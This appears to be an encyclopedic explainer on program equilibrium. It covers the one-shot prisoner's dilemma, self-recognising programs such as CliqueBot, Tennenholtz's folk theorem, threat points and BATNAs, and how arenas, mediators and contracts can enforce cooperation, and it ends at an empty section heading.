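# Program Equilibrium: How an Arena and an Adjudicator Can Enforce Cooperation

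## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the idea of submitting programs

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. It applies when each party submits a computer program that can read the other parties' programs and then chooses an action for that party. Tennenholtz named the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and proved that such programs can make cooperation stable even in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where self-interested players would otherwise both refuse to cooperate.

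An arena is a venue that takes a submission from each player, applies rules the players know in advance, and returns an outcome. The adjudicator is the person, body or program that determines the result under those rules. The result selects the actions played in an underlying game, called the base game, which here is usually the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two robbery suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent,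 they get only token sentences on a firearms charge. Each suspect has to decide without knowing what the other will do.

Game theorists label silence "cooperate" (C) and confession "defect" (D), and use numbers in place of prison terms. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses the payoffs below. Higher numbers are better, and each cell lists player 1's payoff before player 2's.

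| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better by 1 in both cases. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In this game, D strictly dominates C for both players.

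A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A player who switched from it to cooperation would see their payoff drop from 1 to 0, while in every other outcome at least one player is cooperating and could gain 1 by defecting. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both payoffs from 1 to 2, but it requires both players to change their choices.

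The game is "one-shot" because the players meet only once. When players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can punish the other's defection later, and this threat can support cooperation. A one-shot game has no later round in which to punish a defection.

### Why promises and signals do not help

Suppose the players talk beforehand and both promise to cooperate. These promises do not change the payoffs. A player who believes the other's promise expects 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, and a player who doubts the promise has even less reason to cooperate. Promises can work among people who feel bound by them or fear for their reputation, but then the payoffs in the table no longer describe what those people care about.

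Moving in turn does not lead to cooperation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an early example from David Hume, in which two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart and each would benefit from the other's help with the harvest. Once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no reason to help his neighbour, and the neighbour, foreseeing this, does not help him. With the payoffs above, the player who moves last gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. The player who moves first therefore expects defection either way, and defects to get 1 instead of 0.

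A shared signal is more promising because it works in some games, but it fails in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, both do well to obey a traffic light, because a driver who sees red and expects the other to go would rather stop than crash. Robert Aumann generalised this in 1974 as correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommendation from a common source and no player gains by departing from it. Suppose a trusted source recommends cooperation to both players in the prisoner's dilemma, and player 1 believes that player 2 will follow the advice with probability q. Cooperating gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2q, while defecting gives 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so player 1 has no reason to obey, even if certain that player 2 will.

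Under each of these remedies, a player can still defect without changing what the other does. A conditional rule would change the other player's incentives if that player could count on it. If the farmer who moves last could bind himself to imitate his neighbour, the neighbour would get 2 for helping and 1 for not helping, so he would help. But the neighbour cannot count on this, because the last farmer gains by dropping the rule once he has received help.

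Conditional rules also raise a logical difficulty when both players use them. If one player adopts "do the same as the other" and the other adopts "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both adopt "do the same as the other", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them, and the rules don't determine which will happen. The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided the problem in 1971 by arranging conditional strategies in levels, so that a strategy could respond only to strategies on the level below. He found equilibria with mutual cooperation once both players had such strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about this: it is unclear how the players would settle on a level, and a player who has announced a conditional intention may still benefit from ignoring it.

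### The program game

Submitting a program deals with both doubts, provided that the program's output is the player's actual move. A program is a fixed procedure, so its author cannot revise it after seeing the outcome. It also returns a definite action for each opponent, or visibly fails to return one.

In the program game, each player writes a program and submits it without seeing the other's. The arena then runs each program with the other's code as input. Each program returns C or D, and those outputs are the players' moves in the base game. The payoffs come from the same table as before.

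Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define this for two players in roughly these terms. Let Σ be the set of programs that the arena accepts, and let run(p, q) be the action that program p returns when it receives the code of program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1 plays run(p, q) and player 2 plays run(q, p). With u₁ as player 1's payoff in the base game, player 1's payoff in the program game is

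U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

and U₂ has the same form for player 2. A pair of programs (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p in Σ, and

U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every program q in Σ.

In a program equilibrium, neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game, and the only new element is that the players choose programs instead of actions.

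The definition requires every program to stop and return an action against every other, so an arena has to ensure that they do. An obvious approach is for a program to simulate its opponent and respond to the result, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Howard prevented this by requiring an answer within a fixed time or number of steps, and Tennenholtz by using a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Under Tennenholtz's rules, a player who submits an invalid program also receives a payoff worse than any in the base game, and the other players receive one better than any in it, so nobody has a reason to submit an invalid program on purpose.

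### A program that cooperates with its own copy

The simplest program that achieves cooperation cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of exact copies. Tennenholtz based it on an observation he traced to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. CliqueBot only compares the two files and does not try to predict anything, so there is no risk of an endless simulation.

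Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium. The proof takes four steps:

1. If both players submit CliqueBot, both comparisons find identical text. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.
2. Suppose player 1 submits any other program instead. Player 2's CliqueBot finds that the texts differ, and it defects.
3. Player 1's new program now faces a defector. It gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so player 1 gets at most 1, which is less than 2.
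4. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone.

This does not contradict the dominance argument, which compares player 1's two actions while holding player 2's action fixed. In the program game, only player 2's program is fixed, and its output depends on what player 1 submits. The base game still has an outcome in which player 1 gets 3, but no program player 1 submits can reach it when player 2 has submitted CliqueBot.

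Two programs that always defect, or DefectBots, also form a program equilibrium. A DefectBot ignores its input, so no opposing program can make it cooperate. The other player can earn at most 1 against it, which is what another DefectBot earns. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if the base game has a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, the programs that simply play those actions form a program equilibrium. Letting programs read each other therefore adds better equilibria but doesn't remove mutual defection.

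The table below shows the program game when the players can choose only among CliqueBot, DefectBot and CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates.

| | CliqueBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

The CliqueBot equilibrium is more stable than the DefectBot equilibrium, because a player who leaves it loses at least 1. A player can leave the DefectBot equilibrium for CliqueBot without losing anything, and if both switch, both gain. Among these three programs, CliqueBot never does worse than DefectBot, but this isn't true among all programs, since somebody could write one that cooperates only with DefectBot.

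Howard called his version of CliqueBot MIRROR. He imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five copies of a program that always defects, in which every copy plays every other copy once. Each defector gets 1 against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

A program can describe itself completely without containing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Howard showed how in ordinary English, and then in the programming language BASIC. His English instructions end with a quoted copy of all the instructions that come before it. To recognise a copy of itself, the program checks that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The quoted passage does not need to contain another quotation,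 so there is no infinite regress. In Tennenholtz's arena, each program receives both source files and can simply compare them.

One might object that two players with identical programs are really one player, so no dilemma exists between them. Howard replied that the programs need not be identical throughout, because each could check only the part of the other's code that deals with the prisoner's dilemma. He added that a programmer could write two different programs that each recognise the other but not themselves. The players also have separate payoffs whatever their code looks like. Each still gets 3 from being the only defector, and would defect alone if some submission made that possible.

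CliqueBot's weakness is its reliance on exact text. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that an extra space, or the same rule with its two halves reversed, is enough to make two programs meant to cooperate defect against each other. Players who can agree on the exact code beforehand avoid this problem, but players who write their programs independently probably won't. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the opponent's program does rather than how it is written.

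### Where the idea came from

Several people came up with CliqueBot independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 in an unpublished paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard learned of that paper only when his own was about to go to print, and acknowledged it in a closing note. He credited the idea that players might recognise each other's type to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players who each have a number encoding their program written on their forehead.

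Howard's purpose was partly philosophical. Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate and expect the other to do the same. The standard reply is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and philosophers still disagree about who is right. Howard replaced the players with programs to make the argument precise. Each program reads the other's code and acts on what it finds, so nobody has to assume that similar minds choose alike.

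In *Computability Restraints*, a chapter on the limits of computation in games, Rubinstein (1998) compared three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" does not work as a procedure because it does not determine an action when the opponent follows the same rule. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires each player to know intentions that depend on that player's own action. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" has neither problem, and a machine can carry it out. Rubinstein credited the self-recognising machine to Howard and referred readers to McAfee as well.

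Tennenholtz's 2004 paper added the name, a formal language for the programs and a general theorem about which payoffs programs can sustain in any game. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

### Running the programs, determining the result and carrying it out

The proof for CliqueBot assumes an arena that runs the submissions, determines the result, and has the result carried out, all without error. One computer may do all three jobs, but in practice different parties can be responsible for each job, and each can fail separately.

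The arena executes each program with the other's true code as input. If player 1 could show CliqueBot to player 2's program while running DefectBot, player 2's program would cooperate and player 1 would collect 3. The arena must therefore ensure that the code a program reads is the code the arena runs.

The adjudicator determines the result, which requires rules for programs that exceed the time limit or contain an error, and for whether two files that differ by a space count as identical. Filan described a tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site, in which entrants wrote short JavaScript programs and any program that ran for too long was disqualified. Such rules become part of the game and can change which program is best to submit. Tennenholtz's extreme payoffs for invalid code may be hard to impose in a real arena, but a milder rule that counts invalid code as a defection would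 also preserve the CliqueBot equilibrium, because a player who submitted invalid code would get 1 instead of 2.

Tennenholtz noted that the computer that runs the programs need not have the authority to execute the actions they select. In his example, two computer owners each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, and each would most like to use the other's space while keeping their own closed. If the arena controls both disks, it opens them when the programs output mutual cooperation, and the equilibrium holds. If the arena only announces that both disks should be open, each owner still has to open their own and can raise their payoff by 1 by leaving it closed. They are then back in the original prisoner's dilemma, with the announcement as one more shared signal. The result binds them only if somebody has the power to turn the programs' outputs into the players' real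 actions.

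## Finding each side's BATNA and the outcomes an arena can enforce

Before entering an arena, a player needs to know what they would get without it, because the arena has to offer at least that much. "Without it" can refer to several amounts:

- The threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible.
- The equilibrium payoff is what a player gets when everyone plays the base game in their own interest, using programs that cannot read each other or no programs at all.
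- The BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what a player gets if the players reach no deal. It may come from outside the base game, for example from a deal with somebody else.

### Threat points and equilibrium payoffs

A mixed strategy chooses among a player's actions with fixed probabilities. Let s₋ᵢ stand for the mixed strategies of everyone except player i, and aᵢ for an action of player i. Player i's threat point is

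vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ].

The inner part is player i's payoff from the best reply to the others' strategies. The outer part minimizes this payoff over the others' strategies.

In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 harms player 1 most by defecting, which limits player 1's payoff to 1. Player 1's threat point is therefore 1, the same as the equilibrium payoff.

An equilibrium can never pay a player less than their threat point, because each player in an equilibrium is already making a best reply to the others. It can pay more, as it does in Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

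| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to a payoff of 1 by going straight, since player 1's best reply is then to swerve. Player 2 can't push that payoff lower by mixing, because if player 2 goes straight with probability p, player 1 gets 2 − p by swerving, which is never below 1. Player 1's threat point is therefore 1.

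Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and gets 3 while the other swerves and gets 1. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/2, so they crash one time in four. Against such an opponent, the expected payoff is 1.5 for both swerving (2 − 1/2) and going straight (3 × 1/2), so neither driver gains by changing.

A traffic light that sends each driver straight half the time while the other swerves would do better still, giving each an expected payoff of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Drivers who already have a traffic light therefore don't need an arena to get that payoff.

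### BATNAs and where they come from

Roger Fisher and William Ury coined the term BATNA in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*, according to CRInfo (2003), an online reference on conflict resolution. They proposed that a negotiator should accept an offer only if it beats their BATNA. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) traces the idea to the "threat" and "disagreement" points of game theory. The deals that both sides prefer to their BATNAs form the zone of possible agreement. If either side prefers its BATNA to every deal on offer, the zone is empty.

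Sebenius also points out that a party's BATNA may involve negotiating or depend on the other side, though many textbooks describe it in ways that rule out one or the other. The best alternative to a deal with one company is often a deal with another. A dockworkers' union and the shipping companies on the US West Coast will still have to deal with each other after talks fail, so each side's BATNA is whatever follows from its refusal, including a strike or more talks. It is also a mistake to say that someone has "no BATNA", since a refusal always leads to something, even if it is dismissal or prison.

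If two players in a prisoner's dilemma have no other offers and fail to agree on an arena, they play the base game. Each player's BATNA is then 1, the same as the threat point and the equilibrium payoff. The table shows how these three amounts differ in other cases.

| | Threat point | Equilibrium payoff | BATNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no other offers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken, if refusal leads to the mixed equilibrium | 1 | 3, 1 or 1.5 | 1.5 |
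| Prisoner's dilemma, player A has an outside offer of 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 for A, 1 for B |

The first two columns follow from the payoff table, but a BATNA takes investigation, and its holder can get it wrong. Subramanian's *What is BATNA?* describes a homeowner who nearly switched to an insurance policy 30% cheaper than his renewal quote. Its coverage turned out to be worse, so his alternative was weaker than the price suggested. In an arena, the equivalent mistake is to compare an outside offer with a payoff of 2 without converting both to the same units.

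A player can also improve a BATNA before negotiating. Sebenius quotes Steve Holtzman of Millennium Pharmaceuticals, who phoned six other companies whenever a deal with one company looked possible. The takeover lawyer Martin Lipton estimated that bringing in another bidder early was worth around 50 percent, while bargaining harder at the end was worth 1 or 2 percent. These are practitioners' impressions, but they suggest that much of the bargaining over an arena's terms happens before anyone writes a program.

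### Tennenholtz's theorem

The threat point sets the limit on what programs can enforce. Tennenholtz allowed a program to return a probability for each action, with the computer then making the draw. Call a list of payoffs, one for each player, feasible if the players can produce it with mixed strategies drawn independently of each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state his theorem in roughly this form:

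A list of payoffs is the result of some program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives every player at least their threat point.

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. The original folk theorems are about repeated games, but programs that read each other's code can support similar outcomes in a single round.

Tennenholtz showed that every such list is reachable by writing a single program for all the players to submit. For n players, it stores n² instructions. Of these, n are targets, which specify what each player does if everybody has submitted this program. The other n(n − 1) are punishments, which specify, for each possible deviator i, what every other player must do to hold i to the threat point vᵢ.

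When the arena runs the program for player j, the program compares each of the other files with its own. If player i's file differs, it plays j's part in the punishment of i and stops. If all the files match, it plays j's target. The proof is then short:

1. If everybody submits the program, all the files match, and the players carry out the targets. Player i gets the intended payoff wᵢ.
2. If player i alone submits something else, every other program detects the difference and plays its part in the punishment of i.
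3. By the definition of the threat point, player i can get at most vᵢ against this punishment.
4. Since wᵢ is at least vᵢ, player i has not gained.

If both targets are to cooperate and both punishments are to defect, the program behaves like CliqueBot. In Chicken, the target can be to swerve and the punishment to go straight. Two players who submit this program each get 2, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. In the base game, either player could get 3 by going straight while the other swerves.

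The programs need a separate punishment for each deviator because the action that hurts one player may not hurt another. Punishing may also hurt the punisher, as when both drivers in Chicken go straight. The equilibrium still holds because nobody deviates in it, but if somebody submits the wrong file by mistake, the punishment may be carried out and hurt the punisher too.

Conversely, no program equilibrium gives any player less than their threat point. For two players, this follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees that player 1 has a mixed strategy that gets at least v₁ whatever player 2 does. Player 1 can always submit a program that ignores the other file and plays this strategy. If a pair of programs gave player 1 less than v₁, player 1 would gain by switching to that program, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

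With more players, the converse holds because Tennenholtz's programs can only test whether files are identical. They therefore respond with the same mixed strategies to any file that matches no other player's. A deviator can submit the best reply to those strategies and earn at least the threat point.

### The range in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y. Multiplying out the payoff table gives

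u₁ = 1 − x + 2y and u₂ = 1 − y + 2x.

Each player loses 1 by cooperating and gives the other 2. The enforceable payoffs are those where both u₁ and u₂ are at least 1. They fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). An arena can enforce mutual cooperation, but it can also enforce an outcome in which player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 1, the same as under mutual defection. It can even enforce an outcome that is poor for both, such as 1.1 each when both cooperate with probability 0.1. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players choose.

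This range depends on the power to punish. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) compares two kinds of intermediary that move on the players' behalf. The first cannot react when a player opts out, so the others still play as planned. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can sustain only mutual defection, because defection is dominant. The second can direct the remaining players against whoever opts out, so it can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least their threat point.

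Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also identify the games in which even the stronger intermediary can sustain only one outcome. In these games, each player has an action that guarantees at least what they get in that outcome, and every other outcome has a lower total payoff once the players' payoffs are suitably scaled, so any other plan would leave somebody with less than they could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees each player 1, but mutual cooperation raises the total from 2 to 4, so an arena has something to enforce. This check is worth making before building one.

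### What shared randomness adds

Tennenholtz considered only independent draws, and noted that his theorem does not cover every average of the payoffs in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma and in the version of Chicken above, this makes no difference, because independent draws already reach every such average. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give a game where it does matter:

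| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is always the better action, and each player's threat point is 2. Both players could average more than 2 by taking turns relinquishing, but they cannot take turns in a single round. If each relinquishes independently with probability r, each expects 2 + 6r − 8r², which peaks at 3.125 when r = 3/8. If one coin toss decides who relinquishes, each expects 5. Independent choices yield less because the players sometimes both fight or both relinquish.

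The players can run the toss themselves, without a trusted outsider. In a scheme that Kalai and colleagues describe for a similar game, each player puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One player gets the better position if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they differ. If either player picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, the toss is fair whatever the other picks. The numbers must stay hidden until both are in, or whoever submits second could choose the winner. Kalai and colleagues suggest that each player could instead openly submit a very large number with either two or three prime factors, and reveal the factors later.

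With three or more players, shared randomness can also make punishment harsher. Henzinger and Thejaswini study games in which some players share a source of randomness. In one, three players face a fourth. All four call heads or tails, and the three win only if every call matches. The three win with probability 1/8 if they randomise independently, but 1/2 if they share a coin. If the fourth player gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, an arena that supplies the coin can therefore lower that player's threat point from 7/8 to 1/2.

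### The right to walk away

Tennenholtz's theorem assumes that the players are already in the arena. A player who can refuse to enter will compare the arena's outcome with their BATNA, which may be well above their threat point.

In Chicken, an arena can enforce the outcome in which player 1 goes straight and gets 3 while player 2 swerves and gets 1, because 1 is player 2's threat point. But if player 2 could refuse the arena and get 1.5, the payoff from the mixed equilibrium, player 2 would refuse this outcome. If player 1 goes straight with probability s and player 2 always swerves, player 1 gets 2 + s and player 2 gets 2 − s. Player 2 gets at least the threat point for any s up to 1, but at least the BATNA of 1.5 only for s up to 0.5. If both players can leave for 1.5, the best deals range from 2.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2 to 1.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2.

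The value of leaving depends on what happens to the other side's program. If player 1's program still goes straight when player 2 refuses to take part, player 2 has to swerve and gets 1. Leaving is worth 1.5 only if player 1's program is also cancelled and both drivers then play the mixed equilibrium.

Kalai and colleagues call their arenas "voluntary", but they mean only that a player may play the base game without a conditional commitment. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma and can hire lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. A spouse without a lawyer can choose any action, but still faces aggression from the other spouse's flexible lawyer, and so gets at most 1 with the payoffs used here. This freedom guarantees a player the threat point but not a better BATNA, so the rules should specify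 whether one player's refusal also releases the others from their programs.

### An outside offer in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B face the usual prisoner's dilemma, and a third party has offered A a deal worth 2.2. B has no other offer, and its BATNA is 1. A will turn down mutual cooperation because it gives A only 2.

They can still agree if A is sometimes allowed to defect. Let B always cooperate and A defect with probability q. A then gets 2(1 − q) + 3q = 2 + q, and B gets 2(1 − q) + 0q = 2 − 2q. A accepts if 2 + q is at least 2.2, so q must be at least 0.2. B accepts if 2 − 2q is at least 1, so q can be at most 0.5. Both can therefore accept any q from 0.2 to 0.5.

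| q | A gets | B gets | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | A prefers the outside offer |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | A is indifferent |
| 0.35 | 2.35 | 1.3 | both gain |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | B is indifferent |

Tennenholtz's program can carry out any of these deals. Its targets are "defect with probability q" for A and "cooperate" for B, and its punishment for both is defection. A and B must agree on q beforehand so that their files match.

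More generally, let a and b be the two BATNAs, with a at least 2. A needs q to be at least a − 2, and B needs it to be at most 1 − b/2, so a deal of this kind exists only if a ≤ 3 − b/2. With b = 1, a can be as high as 2.5. With a = 2.2, no value of q satisfies both sides if b is more than 1.6, and they should not use the arena.

A's fallback also depends on whether it must decline the outside offer before submitting a program. If it must, its fallback is then only the threat point of 1, and an arena could enforce outcomes that pay A far less than 2.2. A should therefore get q fixed in writing before declining. If the offer instead stays open during the game, taking it becomes a third action worth 2.2 to A whatever B does. This raises A's threat point to 2.2, and no program equilibrium can pay A less.

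### When a BATNA is unknown or overstated

If A gains from having an outside offer, A also gains from pretending to have one. Suppose A's true BATNA is 1, but A claims 2.2 and B believes it. B then agrees to q = 0.2, which raises A's payoff from 2 to 2.2 and lowers B's from 2 to 1.6. If B also exaggerates and claims 1.8, A demands a q of at least 0.2 while B accepts at most 0.1. The deal fails, although both would have gained from plain mutual cooperation. Each side also has a reason to talk down the other's alternatives, as the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School warns.

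The simplest remedy is for A to prove that its offer exists. If the offer is in writing, the adjudicator can inspect it and can keep sensitive details from B.

Without proof that A has the 2.2 offer, B has to weigh the risk that it is real. Suppose B thinks the offer is real with probability h, takes A's BATNA to be 1 otherwise, and can make only one proposal. If B proposes q = 0.2, A accepts in either case and B gets 1.6. If B proposes plain mutual cooperation, B gets 2 if A has no outside offer and 1 if A has one and leaves, for an average of 2 − h. B should therefore make the concession if h is above 0.4. Below that, B does better on average by proposing plain mutual cooperation, but loses the deal whenever A's offer is real.

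*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies the same problem in a model of war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and country 2 can accept or fight. Country 2's BATNA is its chance of winning minus the cost of fighting, and only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept. A strong country 2 then fights, and both countries lose what they spend on the war. Country 2 cannot prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak country would say the same.

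Inspection could settle the question, but in this model the inspectors would also learn the location of a weak point that country 1 could attack. A strong country 2 therefore prefers not to let them in. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, country 2's program reveals its information only if country 1's program commits to making a suitable offer and not attacking the weak point. They prove that with such programs, every efficient outcome that gives each player at least the payoff they could be held to, given what they know, can be an equilibrium.

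This works only for information that a player can verify, since evidence that a program could fake would be no better than a claim. It is also unnecessary if country 2 can prove its strength without exposing the weak point, because a strong country would then do so at once, and country 1 could take silence as a sign of weakness. This suggests that an arena should ask for the narrowest proof that settles the point, such as the value of an outside offer without the name of the company that made it.

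### The closed-source baseline

Another proposal defines each player's BATNA as what they would get if the delegates (the programs that act for the players) could not read each other's code. This avoids relying on the players' claims about their alternatives. The arena or the delegates would then reject any deal that gives a player less than their BATNA.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if the programs get no information about each other, the program equilibria in which each player submits one definite program have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's Nash equilibria in definite actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the closed-source baseline is therefore 1 each. The result also holds when programs get some information about each other, as long as a player can change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. For instance, if the opponent sees only a program's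 answers to some test questions, a player could submit a program that passes the tests and defects in the real game. Such an arena enforces no more than the base game does, even though it discloses part of each program.

The baseline is attractive mainly because a player cannot raise it by making threats. In Chicken, player 1 might announce a program that always goes straight and demand that player 2 accept a payoff of 1. If player 1 expects player 2's program to refuse any deal below the baseline, the threat is not worth making, because refusal leads to a crash. But the refusal deters player 1 only if player 1 knows about it before choosing a program. Once player 1's program is fixed on going straight, player 2 gets 0 by refusing and 1 by giving in.

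Chicken also shows that there may be more than one possible baseline. Its closed-source equilibria give a player 3, 1 or 1.5, and each player would prefer the one that favours them. A rule that treats both players alike would select the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 1.5. That is a reasonable convention for a symmetric game, but the players have to accept it in advance, and asymmetric games may have no obvious equivalent.

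The baseline also ignores anything beyond the payoff table. When A has the outside offer, the baseline gives 1 instead of 2.2, so A would reject an arena that used it. An adjudicator could start from the closed-source payoff and raise it for any outside offer a player can prove. A player with a real offer but no proof would still have to choose between accepting the arena's terms and leaving.

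## Choosing between programs, a mediator and a contract

Once both sides know what they would get without a deal, they need a way to make their cooperation conditional. Programs are one way, but they require each player to write code and let the other's program read it. Three other designs work without programs that read each other:

- A mediator moves for the players who delegate to it, by a published rule that depends on who has delegated.
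- A contract leaves the players to move for themselves, but changes the payoffs by payments between them that depend on their actions.
- Conditional commitment functions suit actions that come in amounts, such as donations or cuts in emissions. Each player states how much they will contribute for every amount the others might contribute.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that mediators and contracts can both support, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any definite outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the base game. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome. Subgame perfect means that each player's plan remains a best reply at every later stage, so nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out. The choice between the two therefore depends on what each requires of the players and the adjudicator.

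### A mediator that moves for the players

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed mediators of this kind and developed the theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator cannot force anybody to use it, and a player can always choose an action in the base game directly. For the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator's rule is: if both delegate, both cooperate; if only one delegates, defect for that one. Each player now has three options:

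| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates or defects directly, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting. If the other player also delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. It also earns more than cooperating directly, whatever the other player does.

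Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 from either defecting or delegating, so switching gains nothing. But a player who sees even a small chance that the other will delegate should delegate too.

These are the same payoffs as in the game between CliqueBot, DefectBot and CooperateBot, with delegating in place of CliqueBot. The mediator has the advantage of limiting players to these three options, so nobody can undo the dominance of delegating by submitting a program that cooperates only with DefectBot. The players also don't have to agree on exact text, since the mediator holds the only copy of the rule.

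*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the general definition of a mediator. A mediator specifies the messages each player may send and a joint strategy for every group of players who might delegate. With two players, it must cover three cases: both delegate, only player 1 does, or only player 2 does. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a single message, "I delegate", is enough to implement any equilibrium in which everybody delegates. They also proved that for every symmetric game, some mediator makes delegating an equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff.

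Because the strategy is joint, the mediator can decide several players' actions with one coin toss. In the game where two players each fight or relinquish, it could choose at random which delegator relinquishes, giving each an expected payoff of 5 without sealed envelopes or large numbers.

All this depends on the mediator's power to make moves. An adjudicator who can only recommend actions is like the trusted source whose advice to cooperate each player ignored. Recommendations can still be useful in other games. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies games with many players, where no one player's action affects another much. The mediator collects reports of the players' preferences and suggests an action to each, and following the suggestion is close to a best reply. This helps players who don't know each other's preferences find an approximate equilibrium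 of the base game, but it gives them no reason to cooperate when defecting is clearly better.

Because the mediator moves for the players, it can also harm them by breaking its rule. If it cooperates for player 1 when player 2 has defected directly, player 1 gets 0, which is less than the threat point. Players should therefore delegate only if they can check that the mediator will follow the published rule, or can penalize it if it does not.

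### Agreements that groups cannot break

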